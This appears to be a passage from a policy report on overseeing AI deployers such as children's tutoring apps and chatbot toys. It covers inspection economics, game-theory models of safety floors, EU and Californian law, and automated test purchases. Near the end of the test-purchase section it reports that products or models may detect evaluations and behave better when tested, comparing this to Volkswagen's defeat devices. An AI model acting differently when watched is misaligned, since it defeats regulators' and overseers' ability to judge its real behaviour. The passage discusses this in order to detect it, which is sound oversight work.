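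The FDA has often made such exceptions. ProPublica found that it let in at least 150 drugs and ingredients from more than 20 banned factories, nearly all of them in India. When the agency banned two Intas plants in 2023, it also granted them more than 50 exemptions. Some exemptions lasted for years.

Janet Woodcock, who approved many of the exemptions, called them a practical approach. The FDA required extra checks on the exempted drugs before they were shipped, sometimes by an independent laboratory, and one former official thought there was only a tiny chance that the drugs were unsafe. Current and former inspectors objected that the checks relied on companies whose test results had helped prompt the ban. The FDA did not routinely test the drugs itself, so neither side can show what share was bad. ProPublica found more than 600 complaints about exempted drugs from three factories, mentioning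 about 70 hospitalisations and nine deaths, but a complaint doesn't prove that the drug was to blame.

Exemptions also weaken deterrence at other plants. If a company expects an even chance of exemption, the nominal penalty in the earlier example has to double to about $952,000 to deter it. A company can improve its chance of an exemption by becoming the main supplier of an essential drug. The FDA contributed to dependence on such suppliers when it approved more than 250 generics from Sun Pharma, another Indian company, while inspectors kept finding problems in its factories. "They grew to be monsters and now we can't go back," a former inspector said of such firms.

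Inspectors who feared causing shortages might also hold back from giving bad grades. Republicans on a House committee suspected that this fear explained a fall in FDA warning letters, but the agency denied it. Some evidence suggests the fear is usually misplaced. Gies Business' *Study* (2025) describes research on 20 years of FDA inspections, which found that plants with the worst grade were 96.4% less likely to have shortages in the following 12 months, and plants with the middle grade 77.2% less likely. An earlier government study had found the opposite, but badly run plants tend to have both poor inspections and shortages, and the newer research used statistical methods meant to separate the effect of a bad grade from that of bad management. It attributes the lower risk to plants fixing their production lines after a bad inspection.

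Effects that large are surprising, and the estimates depend on how well the method removed the differences between plants. Even if the estimates are right, they are averages over thousands of inspections, so they are little help in understanding cases like the cisplatin shortage. That shortage happened because one plant supplied so much of the market that its closure affected supply everywhere.

A regulator would face the same bind with an AI supplier if customers couldn't move elsewhere quickly. Suppose it suspends a host that carries a share $x$ of all traffic, and every other host can take on extra work equal to a share $c$ of what it already does. The others can absorb the traffic if

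$$c(1-x) \ge x, \quad\text{or}\quad x \le \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If each host had 10% spare capacity, the regulator could suspend one carrying up to about 9% of all traffic without causing a shortage. If it suspended one carrying 30%, the others could take on only 7% of all traffic, and 23% of requests would go unanswered.

If a host runs an open-weight model badly, its customers can get the same model from another host. But if a developer has to withdraw a closed model, nobody else can supply it, even if they have spare computing. A hospital that had spent months testing its software with the closed model would have to start again with a different one. The tutoring firm could switch in an afternoon, though it too should repeat its tests. A regulator could close the tutoring firm without this concern, because parents have plenty of other apps to choose from.

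An AI regulator would often have a milder option than a ban. It could tell the supplier to add a filter or go back to an earlier version, which might take days, whereas the Sun factory that the FDA banned in 2022 was still banned two and a half years later. The regulator's choice would be hardest if a dangerous fault had no quick repair and essential services already relied on the model.

### Twice as many pollution inspections in India

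Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with an environmental regulator in India to test whether more inspections increase compliance. They doubled the rate of inspection at a randomly chosen group of industrial plants, assigning the extra visits at random instead of letting the regulator decide where to go. The plants in this group complied only slightly better than the others.

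The extra inspections took place, and Duflo and colleagues reported in 2014 that plants in the group were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator caught no more of the extreme polluters, which emitted at least five times the limit, and the researchers estimated that it largely reserved costly penalties for those plants. For ordinary offenders, the experiment therefore mainly raised the chance of a small penalty. If being caught costs a plant $20,000, doubling the yearly chance of being caught from 10% to 20% raises the expected cost from $2,000 to $4,000, which is too little to deter a plant that saves $50,000 by polluting.

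The regulator already knew roughly which plants polluted most. When it chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit the dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues used a statistical model of these choices to estimate that an inspection the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. Even so, they thought the regulator's information was poor and that better monitoring would cut emissions.

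Every plant in the experiment already faced some inspections, so it doesn't show that inspections are useless. It suggests that extra visits achieve little if inspectors visit the wrong plants or if most offenders face only small penalties. A new AI regulator might have both problems. It would know almost nothing about most small deployers, so its early inspections could be close to random.

### What it would take to inspect AI deployers

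The European Union's AI Act already calls for this kind of supervision. National market surveillance authorities enforce its rules for AI systems, while the EU's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. A national authority would therefore be responsible for any checks on a product like the tutoring app.

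To estimate how many inspectors these authorities would need, suppose there are 10,000 deployers to inspect, an inspection takes 40 staff-hours including the report, and an inspector spends 1,600 hours a year on inspections. Suppose also that a deployer can save $20,000 a year by having nobody read conversations or answer complaints, and that an inspector would notice this half the time.

| Chance of inspection in a year | Staff-hours a year | Inspectors | Penalty must exceed |
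|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400,000 | 250 | $40,000 |
| 21%, the FDA's rate | 84,000 | 53 | $190,000 |
| 5% | 20,000 | 13 | $800,000 |
| 1% | 4,000 | 3 | $4 million |

Inspecting every deployer once a year would take slightly more people than the FDA has posts in its main pool. If there were 100,000 deployers, it would take 2,500 people.

Forty hours may also be too few. The retired FDA inspector said a one-week visit could take him another week or more to write up. The FDA does roughly five quality inspections a year for each post in its main pool. At that pace, 10,000 inspections a year would take about 2,000 people. Inspectors of AI products could probably work a good deal faster, because they would not have to spend 41 hours travelling to a plant and much of what they needed would be on a server.

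Even with an inspection every year, a $40,000 fine would not deter the owners of a tutoring firm with only $30,000 to lose, though the regulator could also order the app off the market.

Europe has many authorities that could share the work. The international law firm CMS warns in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that so many authorities may apply the rules inconsistently. Member states had to choose their authorities by 2 August 2025, but by March 2026 the Commission's public list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

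These figures count offices, and an office may have only one person who knows about AI, or none. If 2,000 authorities shared 10,000 yearly inspections equally, each would do five, which would take an eighth of one inspector's time. Somebody who inspects only five AI products a year will not get much practice. If each country put its inspectors in a single office instead, the 250 full-time inspectors needed for this work would form teams of about nine.

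Pay could be an obstacle, as it is at the FDA. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 at the AI Office, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than a million. National authorities would not need such people to check whether a tutoring firm answers complaints, but they would need some technical staff to judge whether its tests were any good.

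Better targeting or outside auditors could make a small staff more effective, but any inspection of software soon goes out of date. If a tutoring firm changed its model four times a year and an inspector came every 4.8 years, the firm would run about 19 versions between visits. The inspector could still check whether the firm tested each new version before release and kept the results. As at the Ranbaxy plant, that check would work only if the firm couldn't fill in missing test records the weekend before the visit.

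## Which duties should fall on developers, hosts, stores and deployers

Inspecting 10,000 deployers once a year would take about 250 people. A much smaller team could check the few developers whose models most of those deployers use, which is a reason to put safety duties on developers. The reason to put them on deployers is that they know who their users are. If a tutoring firm's users are ten years old, for example, only the firm knows that. But a rule for one firm changes how much safety work the other firms find worth doing.

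### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analysed this problem as a game, which is a formal description of who chooses what, in which order, and what each player earns. The players are a developer and a deployer, and the game has five steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the deployer or both.
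2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue. The developer gets a share $\delta$.
3. The developer builds the model and brings its safety up to $\beta_0$.
4. The deployer adapts the model and brings the final product's safety up to $\beta_1$.
5. The product earns $r\beta_1$, so a safer product earns more.

Either firm can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. Otherwise the developer's profit, $U_G$, and the deployer's, $U_D$, are

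$$U_G = \delta r\beta_1 - c_0\beta_0^2 \qquad U_D = (1-\delta)r\beta_1 - c_1(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ measure how expensive safety is for each firm. Costs grow with the square of the effort, so each improvement costs more than the one before.

In the paper's example, $r$, $c_0$ and $c_1$ all equal 1. Suppose the developer and deployer split revenue equally. If the deployer raises safety by $x$, it earns an extra $0.5x$ and pays $x^2$, so its profit is highest when it adds 0.25, however safe the model already is. The developer knows that the deployer will add 0.25 and faces the same trade-off, so it also chooses 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each firm earns 0.1875.

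Now suppose the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.49 for the deployer alone. The product already exceeds that floor, but the developer can now invest nothing and leave the deployer to reach 0.49 by itself. The deployer receives 0.245 and spends 0.240. It still complies, because keeping about 0.005 is better than walking away. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

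The same formulas give the results of other rules under an equal split:

| Rule | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Deployer must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Deployer must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
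| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, deployer 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, but a floor of 0.38 does much more harm than one of 0.49, because it cuts safety by almost a quarter. With a floor below 0.375, the developer earns more by investing as before. A floor of 1 on the deployer alone makes the product safe, because the developer has to contribute something to keep the deployer from withdrawing, but the deployer earns nothing.

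When both firms must meet a safety floor, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without rules. A promise alone could not achieve this. If the developer voluntarily invested 0.5, the deployer would add only 0.25 and earn 0.31, while the developer's profit would fall to 0.13. Each firm therefore gains from a rule that binds the other, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

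They proved that however the firms divide revenue, unless one takes it all, some weak floor on the deployer will backfire. The range of harmful floors shrinks as the developer's share falls. If the developer gets a fifth of the revenue, the range runs from 0.45 to 0.5.

In the paper's own calculation, the firms renegotiate the revenue split after the regulator announces the 0.49 floor, and they choose the split with the highest combined profit. The developer then takes 351/400 of the revenue, or about 88%, and invests 0.245. Safety is still 0.49, and the deployer earns nothing. Few real firms would sign such a contract, but regulation also backfired in simulations with three other bargaining rules and in a larger set where the firms invested in performance as well as safety.

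### Where the backfiring argument applies

Laufer explains in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that a "weak" floor is at or below the level the firms would have reached anyway, and that the game does not measure the effect of any existing law. Whether a real rule would backfire depends on how closely the market resembles the game.

The game measures safety on a single scale, so the deployer can make up for anything the developer leaves out. That is realistic for a filter, which either firm could supply, but less so for a weakness inside a rented model, which the tutoring firm could neither find nor repair. If deployers couldn't meet their safety floor without the developer's work, a developer that stopped doing that work would lose its customers.

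The game also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. If parents can't tell whether an app has a safeguard, the safeguard brings in no extra revenue, and neither firm will invest in it without a rule. There is then no investment for a floor to reduce. A floor is therefore more likely to backfire on faults that customers notice, such as rude answers, than on the rare, hidden failures that most need a rule.

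Poor enforcement makes the problem worse. Laufer and colleagues assume that penalties are strict enough for everyone to comply. Suppose instead that the deployer ignores the 0.49 floor half the time, and the developer can't predict when. With the same payoffs, the developer then profits most by investing 0.125. Final safety is 0.49 when the deployer complies and 0.375 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.43. The developer cuts back because it relies on the deployer to raise safety to the floor, which the deployer does only half the time.

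### Competing deployers and rival developers

The game has only one deployer in each market, so it cannot show what happens when many compete. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one developer that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The developer invests in safety first, then negotiates a fee with each firm, and then the firms invest. In this setup, weak safety floors did not backfire.

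The reason is how the deployers behave. In Laufer and colleagues' example, the deployer adds 0.25 to the safety level it receives, so a developer that cuts its own work makes the final product less safe. Without a floor to make up the difference, the developer would lose revenue. In Tsoy's analysis, accidents cost deployers money, so each has a target level of safety and makes up whatever the developer leaves undone. A floor below the target changes nothing, and a higher one makes the product safer.

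Tsoy found that competition pushes deployers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. But competition also lowers profits, which can reduce total investment in safety. The developer's incentive to invest in safety grows with the number of deployers, since one improvement to its model benefits all of them. If there are enough deployers, the developer may do all the safety work and the deployers none.

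Even so, the developer may do too little. Suppose an improvement costs $60,000 and saves 10,000 deployers $10 each in accident costs, or $100,000 in total. If the developer recovers only half of that through higher fees, it loses $10,000 on the improvement. The deployers would all gain by sharing the cost, but each negotiates alone. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy to the developer could help, as could a minimum standard for the model itself, if it isn't so strict that the developer leaves the market.

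These results hold only if accidents are costly to deployers. Tsoy's analysis covers frequent, minor errors and excludes catastrophes. A tutoring firm whose customers would never notice a missing safeguard would set a safety target close to zero, so even a low minimum standard could make a difference.

Rules for developers can have side effects. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a market that a rival developer enters later. It studies openness (how much a developer publishes to help others adapt its model), not safety. In the analysis, a deployer gets better at adapting a model by using it, so an established developer may charge a low fee at first to help the deployer build up experience and stay. If a regulator requires full openness, the rival's model becomes so easy to adopt that the established developer can't keep the deployer, so it charges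 a high fee before the rival enters. The deployer then spends less on adaptation, which includes evaluating how the model behaves. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the early loss outweighs the later benefits.

The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience carries over to other models. It probably does for the tutoring firm, which can easily change models, but less so for a hospital.

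Of the two safety analyses, only the one by Laufer and colleagues gives a reason to think that a low minimum safety standard for deployers alone could reduce safety. In Tsoy's analysis, a minimum standard for either developers or deployers improves safety or leaves it unchanged, unless it is so strict that firms abandon the model. Neither analysis includes hosts, stores or customers who open a second account under another name.

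### How a suspended toymaker returned to sale

OpenAI's suspension of the toymaker FoloToy in November 2025 showed how much a developer can do without any new law. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models after PIRG reported that the company's bear, Kumma, had discussed sexual fetishes and explained where to find knives. OpenAI told PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Steps In After FoloToy's AI Teddy Bear Talks Inappropriate Sexual Topics*. FoloToy took all its toys off sale and announced a safety audit.

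The audit took a week, and before the end of the month FoloToy was selling the bear again. The web page where owners choose its model offered two versions of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had just released. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, inferred from this that the suspension had ended, but neither company answered when asked. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, however, FoloToy's website sold Kumma for the same $99 with a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

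In March 2026 OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, but FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. According to Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, that claim may have been false, or FoloToy may have opened a new account under another name. OpenAI did not clear this up, so a parent could not find out which company's model was talking to their child.

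The suspension may still have done some good, since the bear performed much better in later tests, but it did not keep FoloToy out of the market for long. The less it costs a customer to replace a model, the weaker a developer's threat to cut that customer off. If the tutoring firm makes a profit of $500 a week and needs two days to switch, a suspension costs it about $140. Because customers can switch between commodity models, it is easier for a regulator to shut down a bad supplier without causing a shortage, but a supplier has little power over a bad customer.

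Developers would have more power over deployers if they told each other which firms they had suspended. FoloToy, for example, could then have lost access to OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's models in one day. But a mistaken suspension could then put a firm out of business, so firms would need a way to appeal.

### What developers ask new customers

To test whether developers check their customers before problems arise, PIRG also signed up for developer access at OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. It reported in March 2026 that the first four asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what PIRG planned to build and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that acted like a children's teddy bear on each of Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's platforms, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults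 and teens*. Each chatbot took less than 15 minutes to build.

Anthropic's question didn't prevent PIRG from building the bear. It could still be useful, because a developer that knows which customers make children's products can monitor them more closely. R.J. Cross of PIRG told Landymore that she would want at least a list of everyone who had declared a children's product.

Developers set stricter rules for their own chatbots than for products that other firms build with their models. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their chatbots, and Anthropic bars everyone under 18. But OpenAI lets toymakers use its models and has said the toymakers are responsible for keeping minors safe. Google forbids other firms to use its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Gemini.

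PIRG's test covered only the first few minutes of the relationship between model developer and customer. OpenAI said it runs classifiers on its customers' traffic to protect minors, but a teddy bear that no child had used would give those classifiers little to detect. A better test would put a children's product with deliberately poor safeguards on each platform, have adults pose as children using it, and measure how long the model developer took to react.

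Closer checks need not be expensive. Searchlab counted four million developers on OpenAI's platform. If 1% of them said they were building something for children, and a member of staff spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 6,700 hours, or just over four people for a year. Some customers would falsely say their product was for adults. But a product's standing instructions usually describe its audience ("you are a patient tutor for children"), and the host receives them with every message, so a simple search could find many of these customers.

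### Hosts, shops and payment companies

Several other companies can also cut off a deployer, but each sees only part of what it does.

| Gatekeeper | What it can see | What it can do | How a deployer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that hosts its own model | Messages and the customer's account | Filter, warn, suspend | Open a new account or use another model |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Almost nothing after publication | Set licence terms, improve the next version | Keep using the old copy |
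| Independent host | Messages and the customer's account | Filter, warn, suspend | Change hosts or run the model itself |
| Shop or app store | The seller and the finished product | Test, refuse, remove | Sell elsewhere or through its own website |
| Payment company | The seller and its sales | Stop payments | Use another company or earn money from advertising |

An independent host has the same technical powers as a developer that hosts its own model, but often less reason to use them. If 20 hosts offer the same open-weight model at nearly the same price, one that turns away careless customers loses their business to the other 19. A rule that applied to every host would remove that disadvantage, at least among hosts that the regulator can reach.

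Developers lose nearly all control over a model when they publish its weights. In June 2026 the American government told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it temporarily withdrew the models for everyone. A few weeks later, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 and then published its weights, as Laufer recounts in Fast Company Middle East. Anthropic could withdraw its models because every request went through a service it controlled, but nobody could withdraw Kimi K3 because other people now have copies.

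Many people also publish altered versions. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. A licence can forbid dangerous uses, but the developer doesn't know who has a copy and can't see what they do with it. Duties on developers of open-weight models therefore have to apply mostly before publication.

Shops have more influence over products that need to reach many customers. On 23 November 2026, more than 150 organisations and experts signed a letter asking Amazon and eBay to stop selling children's toys with AI chatbots. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Amazon removed toys from at least eight brands and now requires brands to get approval and meet extra safety and privacy standards. Walmart said it blocks AI toys that don't meet its certification requirements. Fairplay,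 a child-safety group that signed the letter, said that Amazon's checks had missed a few toys and that eBay had not taken similar action.

Amazon removed Alilo's bunny, which had given sexually explicit answers two years in a row, but it also removed toys from Miko, which says PIRG's 2026 report credited it with the most consistent safeguards. A firm gains nothing from being careful if Amazon removes its toys at the same time as those of careless firms. Amazon has not published the standards for its approval process, so it is unclear whether the process will reward better toys.

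App stores could set similar conditions for the tutoring app. But many medical products in OpenAI's GPT Store likely violate the rules, which suggests that written rules are not enough. A store that takes a share of sales has some reason to overlook faults in a product that sells well.

Payment companies have shown they can force quick changes. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on the pornography site Pornhub after reports of illegal videos, and within days the site removed millions of videos from unverified users. Those videos were public, but a payment company can't see a child's private conversation with an AI tutor. It could act on a fault someone else found but would rarely discover one itself. The sanction is also crude, because a payment company can only cut off the firm's income, not make the firm add a filter.

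### How the law divides the work today

The European Union's AI Act sets different duties for firms at different points in the chain, but it uses some terms differently from this report. In the Act, a "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system, such as a school. The tutoring firm, which sells the app under its own name, is a "provider". The developer is also a "provider", but under separate rules for general-purpose models.

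Those rules require developers to document their models, give information to the firms that build on them and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Developers that release less powerful models under a free and open licence are exempt from most of the documentation duties. As a result, a small firm that runs such a model may get the least information about it as well as the fewest inherited safeguards.

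Under the European Commission's guideline, a firm that trains a model further takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. A tutoring firm that fine-tuned a model on its saved lessons would use a tiny fraction of that, so it would not take on those duties, even though a light fine-tuning run can remove most of a model's refusals.

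The duties for the app depend on its use. An app that schools use to assess pupils and decide what they learn next would probably count as "high-risk". The tutoring firm would have to manage risks, keep technical records, design the app so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after sale. The school would have to follow the instructions and assign someone to oversee its use. Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties for education and similar uses from August 2026 to December 2027. If parents bought the same app for use at home, it might not be high-risk. The firm's main duties under the Act would then be to make clear to children that they are talking to an AI and to avoid certain harmful forms of manipulation.

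The Act also makes allowances for small firms, such as simpler paperwork and lower fees, and the amendments extended some of these to mid-sized companies. The allowance for fines is more troublesome. For most violations, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company, the limit is whichever is lower. A tutoring firm with 1,000 pupils paying €100 a year would face a fine of at most €3,000, far below the $40,000 needed in the earlier calculation even with annual inspections. Deterrence would depend almost entirely on the power to order the app off the market.

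American laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, focus on developers. California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. Its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law can improve the safety of a model that the tutoring firm gets from a large developer, but it imposes no duties on the firm itself or on developers of small models, even though a child's app could run on a model trained with far fewer than $10^{26}$ calculations.

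Rules for companion chatbots do apply to small firms. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers any company that offers Californians a chatbot able to sustain a relationship with its user. The company must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and must remind users to take breaks if it knows they are minors. A tutoring chatbot that remembers a child's troubles and chats like a friend might be covered, while one that only marks sums probably would not.

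In August 2026 California's legislature also passed SB 1119, which would require age checks, tools for parents and independent audits. The bill still needed the governor's signature when *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* (Novak, 2026) reported on it the next day.

Some states have chosen temporary bans on chatbot toys. California will prohibit the manufacture and sale of certain companion chatbot toys for children under 16 for four years, starting in January 2027. New York's five-year ban, which starts in February, covers toys for children aged 12 and under and also applies to distribution. Giella reports that a bill in Pennsylvania proposed a three-year ban. An inspector can enforce a ban by looking at a shop's website, without judging whether a toy's filters are good enough. But a ban on toys doesn't cover the same chatbot in a phone app, and it stops careful toymakers as well as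 careless ones.

General consumer law can fill some of the gaps, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices by firms of almost any size. In March 2026, two senators urged it to investigate whether Mattel and other toymakers were deceptively marketing unsuitable AI toys (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children*, 2026). But the commission usually acts after something has gone wrong, and it can't investigate thousands of small firms at once.

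### Who is left out, and who could do the missing work

Most of these rules don't cover the tutoring app used at home. None of the AI-specific laws described above clearly requires its maker to test it with a child's questions before selling it. The rules may also not cover a pharmacy's chatbot that answers questions about doses, unless it counts as a medical device. Independent hosts have few duties as hosts. Developers of small open-weight models have lighter duties in Europe and none under SB 53.

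*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes a principle for filling such gaps from Shavell's work on accidents. Responsibility should go to whoever can reduce the harm at the lowest cost. When several firms can reduce it, any firm that bears none of the cost of the harm will do too little. The principle therefore favours giving several firms narrow duties over making one firm responsible for everything.

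Developers should test how a model handles dangerous requests and how easily further training weakens its refusals, because they can do so most cheaply. They should include the small, cheap models that small firms use. Developers that host their own models can also warn customers before changing a version, so that the tutoring firm has time to repeat its tests.

Hosts know which model they are running, at what precision and with which filters, so they could easily tell their customers. They could also ask whether a product is for children, look for standing instructions that contradict the customer's answer, and record who the customer is. Reading every conversation would be harder to justify, because it would expose children's private messages to another company, and the host still wouldn't know what a good response would be in each product.

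Only the deployer can do the safety work that depends on how the model is used. The tutoring firm has to test its app on the kinds of messages ten-year-olds write, answer parents and arrange for an adult to step in. A legal minimum for that work would have to be higher than what deployers already do. A lower one would change nothing in Tsoy's analysis and could backfire in Laufer and colleagues' game. Their results also support pairing the minimum for deployers with one for developers. A single demanding standard would burden the smallest firms most, so the minimum could start with a few inexpensive tasks, such as running a fixed set of test conversations after every change of model.

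A shop may be the only firm that a regulator can reach when the deployer is hard to find. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a soft toy for three-year-olds that answered a question about sex with advice for someone in a self-harm crisis. Nobody could find out who made it. A duty on the maker is useless in such a case, but a shop can refuse any toy whose maker it can't identify. It could also test the rest. One Amazon employee who spent a working day talking to each of the 50 or so AI toys that campaigners found on its American site could finish in about ten weeks.

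Duties on app stores and model hosts wouldn't affect a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machine and offers the app free on its own website. Such a firm may not use a payment company either. A duty on the deployer is then almost the only one that applies, and a regulator would have to learn that the app exists before enforcing that duty.

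## Which forms of oversight could cover thousands of deployers

If an inspector costs $100,000 a year and spends 1,600 hours of it on inspections, a 40-hour inspection of a small deployer would cost about $2,500, and inspecting 10,000 deployers once a year would cost $25 million. Cheaper kinds of oversight each miss some faults, and firms that want to cheat will learn which ones. They also differ in how much they burden small firms.

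### Test purchases by software

PIRG's researchers bought toys and talked to them. A regulator could do the same with thousands of products by having a language model play the customer. For children's apps, the programme might run as follows:

1. Staff search app stores, shops and the web for products meant for children, and add any that parents have complained about.
2. They open accounts as a family would, with ordinary payment cards and home internet connections, and enter a child's age.
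3. A model plays a ten-year-old. It works through set situations, such as a sum she keeps getting wrong, a question about medicine or a hint that she is afraid to go home, and returns to some of them a week later.
4. A tester writes to the firm as a worried parent, and records how long it takes to answer and whether it fixes the problem.
5. A second model marks every conversation against written rules. People read the ones it flags, plus a random sample of the rest to find out what it misses.
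6. Staff repeat each serious failure from a new account, send the firm the transcript, and test again after a deadline.

Compiling the list is feasible for at least some fields. PPC Land reports that Deepsee.io, which rates advertising space, collected app store data on 4,346 AI character and companion apps and found that 60% had age ratings that let minors use them.

Britain's advertising regulator, the ASA, already combines software and staff in this way. According to the ASA's *Active Ad Monitoring system*, its software processed more than 60 million ads in 2025 and flagged possible breaches for experts to review. The ASA's *Annual Report 2025* gives a total of 22,383 ads amended or removed that year across all its work. The share of its resources spent on work it starts without waiting for a complaint rose from 5% in 2012 to 45% by the end of 2025, according to the law firm RPC's *ASA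 & CAP 2025 Annual Report*. Ads are easier to check than chatbots, though, because a reviewer may need a long conversation with a chatbot to find out what it says.

Suppose the tester uses one million tokens on each deployer, enough for about 20 conversations of 20 exchanges and for marking them. In November 2026 OpenAI charged $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output for a mid-priced model, gpt-6.1-sol. If nine-tenths of the tokens are input, the bill for 10,000 deployers is

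$$10{,}000 \times (0.9 \times \$2 + 0.1 \times \$10) = \$28{,}000$$

The token bill would be $28,000, or $100,000 if every token were output. Using the cheaper gpt-6-luna would cut the $28,000 to $1,400, but the total would hardly change, because people and subscriptions cost far more than tokens.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | One million per deployer | $28,000 |
| Subscriptions | $10 per product | $100,000 |
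| Opening accounts | Half an hour per product | $312,500 |
| Reading flagged conversations | One hour for each of 2,000 products | $125,000 |
| Total | | $565,500 |

That is about $57 a deployer, or 2% of the cost of a visit. Most of the 2,000 products flagged would be false alarms, because a marking model that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 100 would flag about 18% of harmless products. Toys would cost more to test, because the regulator would have to buy each one. Talking to them would be cheap, since OpenAI's voice model costs $3 an hour, plus the charge for the model behind it.

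Twenty conversations will usually expose a product that fails often. If one conversation in ten goes wrong, the tester has an 88% chance of seeing at least one failure. At one in 100 the chance is 18%, and at one in 100,000 it is about 0.02%. To have a 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, a regulator would need about 3,000 conversations and $420 worth of tokens per product, so it would probably do this only for products it already suspected. Across all products, however, the programme would include 200,000 conversations. If every product used the same model, a fault in it that occurred once in 100,000 conversations would turn up about twice, and staff could connect the two cases if they knew which model each product used and compared the results.

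Conversations reveal little about what a firm does with children's data. A letter published by the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth cites PIRG's finding that some toys collected data without the consent that American law requires. A tester can record what a toy sends over the internet, but cannot see how long the company keeps the recordings or who listens to them. A regulator can demand that information. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* describes how Australia's online safety regulator required four companion-app firms, including Character.AI, to explain in detail how they protected children. Such notices are easy to send, but someone still has to verify the answers.

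A product may also detect that it is being tested. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes how Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that could detect when a car was probably in a laboratory test and make it run differently. A deployer could similarly give safer answers to every new account. The model may even change its answers during a test without the deployer's help. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that models are learning to tell when someone is evaluating them.

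Families could help expose products that behave better in tests than in real use by agreeing in advance to share all of their children's conversations with the regulator. If a product gave unsuitable answers in 1% of test conversations but 5% of comparable real ones, the regulator would have good reason to visit the firm. But few families may be willing to take part, and those who do may be more careful than most.

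### Choosing where to send inspectors

A regulator that can visit only a few deployers needs to choose them well. OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee each year. OSHA used to choose some of its inspections by lottery among workplaces with high injury rates, which let researchers measure the effect of an inspection. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that an inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

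Three researchers used machine learning to predict where an OSHA inspection would prevent the most injuries. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting those workplaces, and nearly as many by inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries. OSHA relied on past injury records, but as the researchers explain in The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, a workplace with a bad record may not be among the most dangerous today, and its managers may not respond to a visit.

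The doubling was calculated from old data, because OSHA never tried the new method. The benefit of an ordinary visit is also uncertain. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, from Arnold Ventures, a funder of the research, reports that the researchers' pre-planned analysis found only 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection over about four years. That result was not quite statistically significant, though it did not adjust for comparison workplaces that OSHA also inspected later. At about $3,400 a visit, preventing one injury cost roughly $1,400 on the higher estimate of injuries prevented and $4,250 on the lower.

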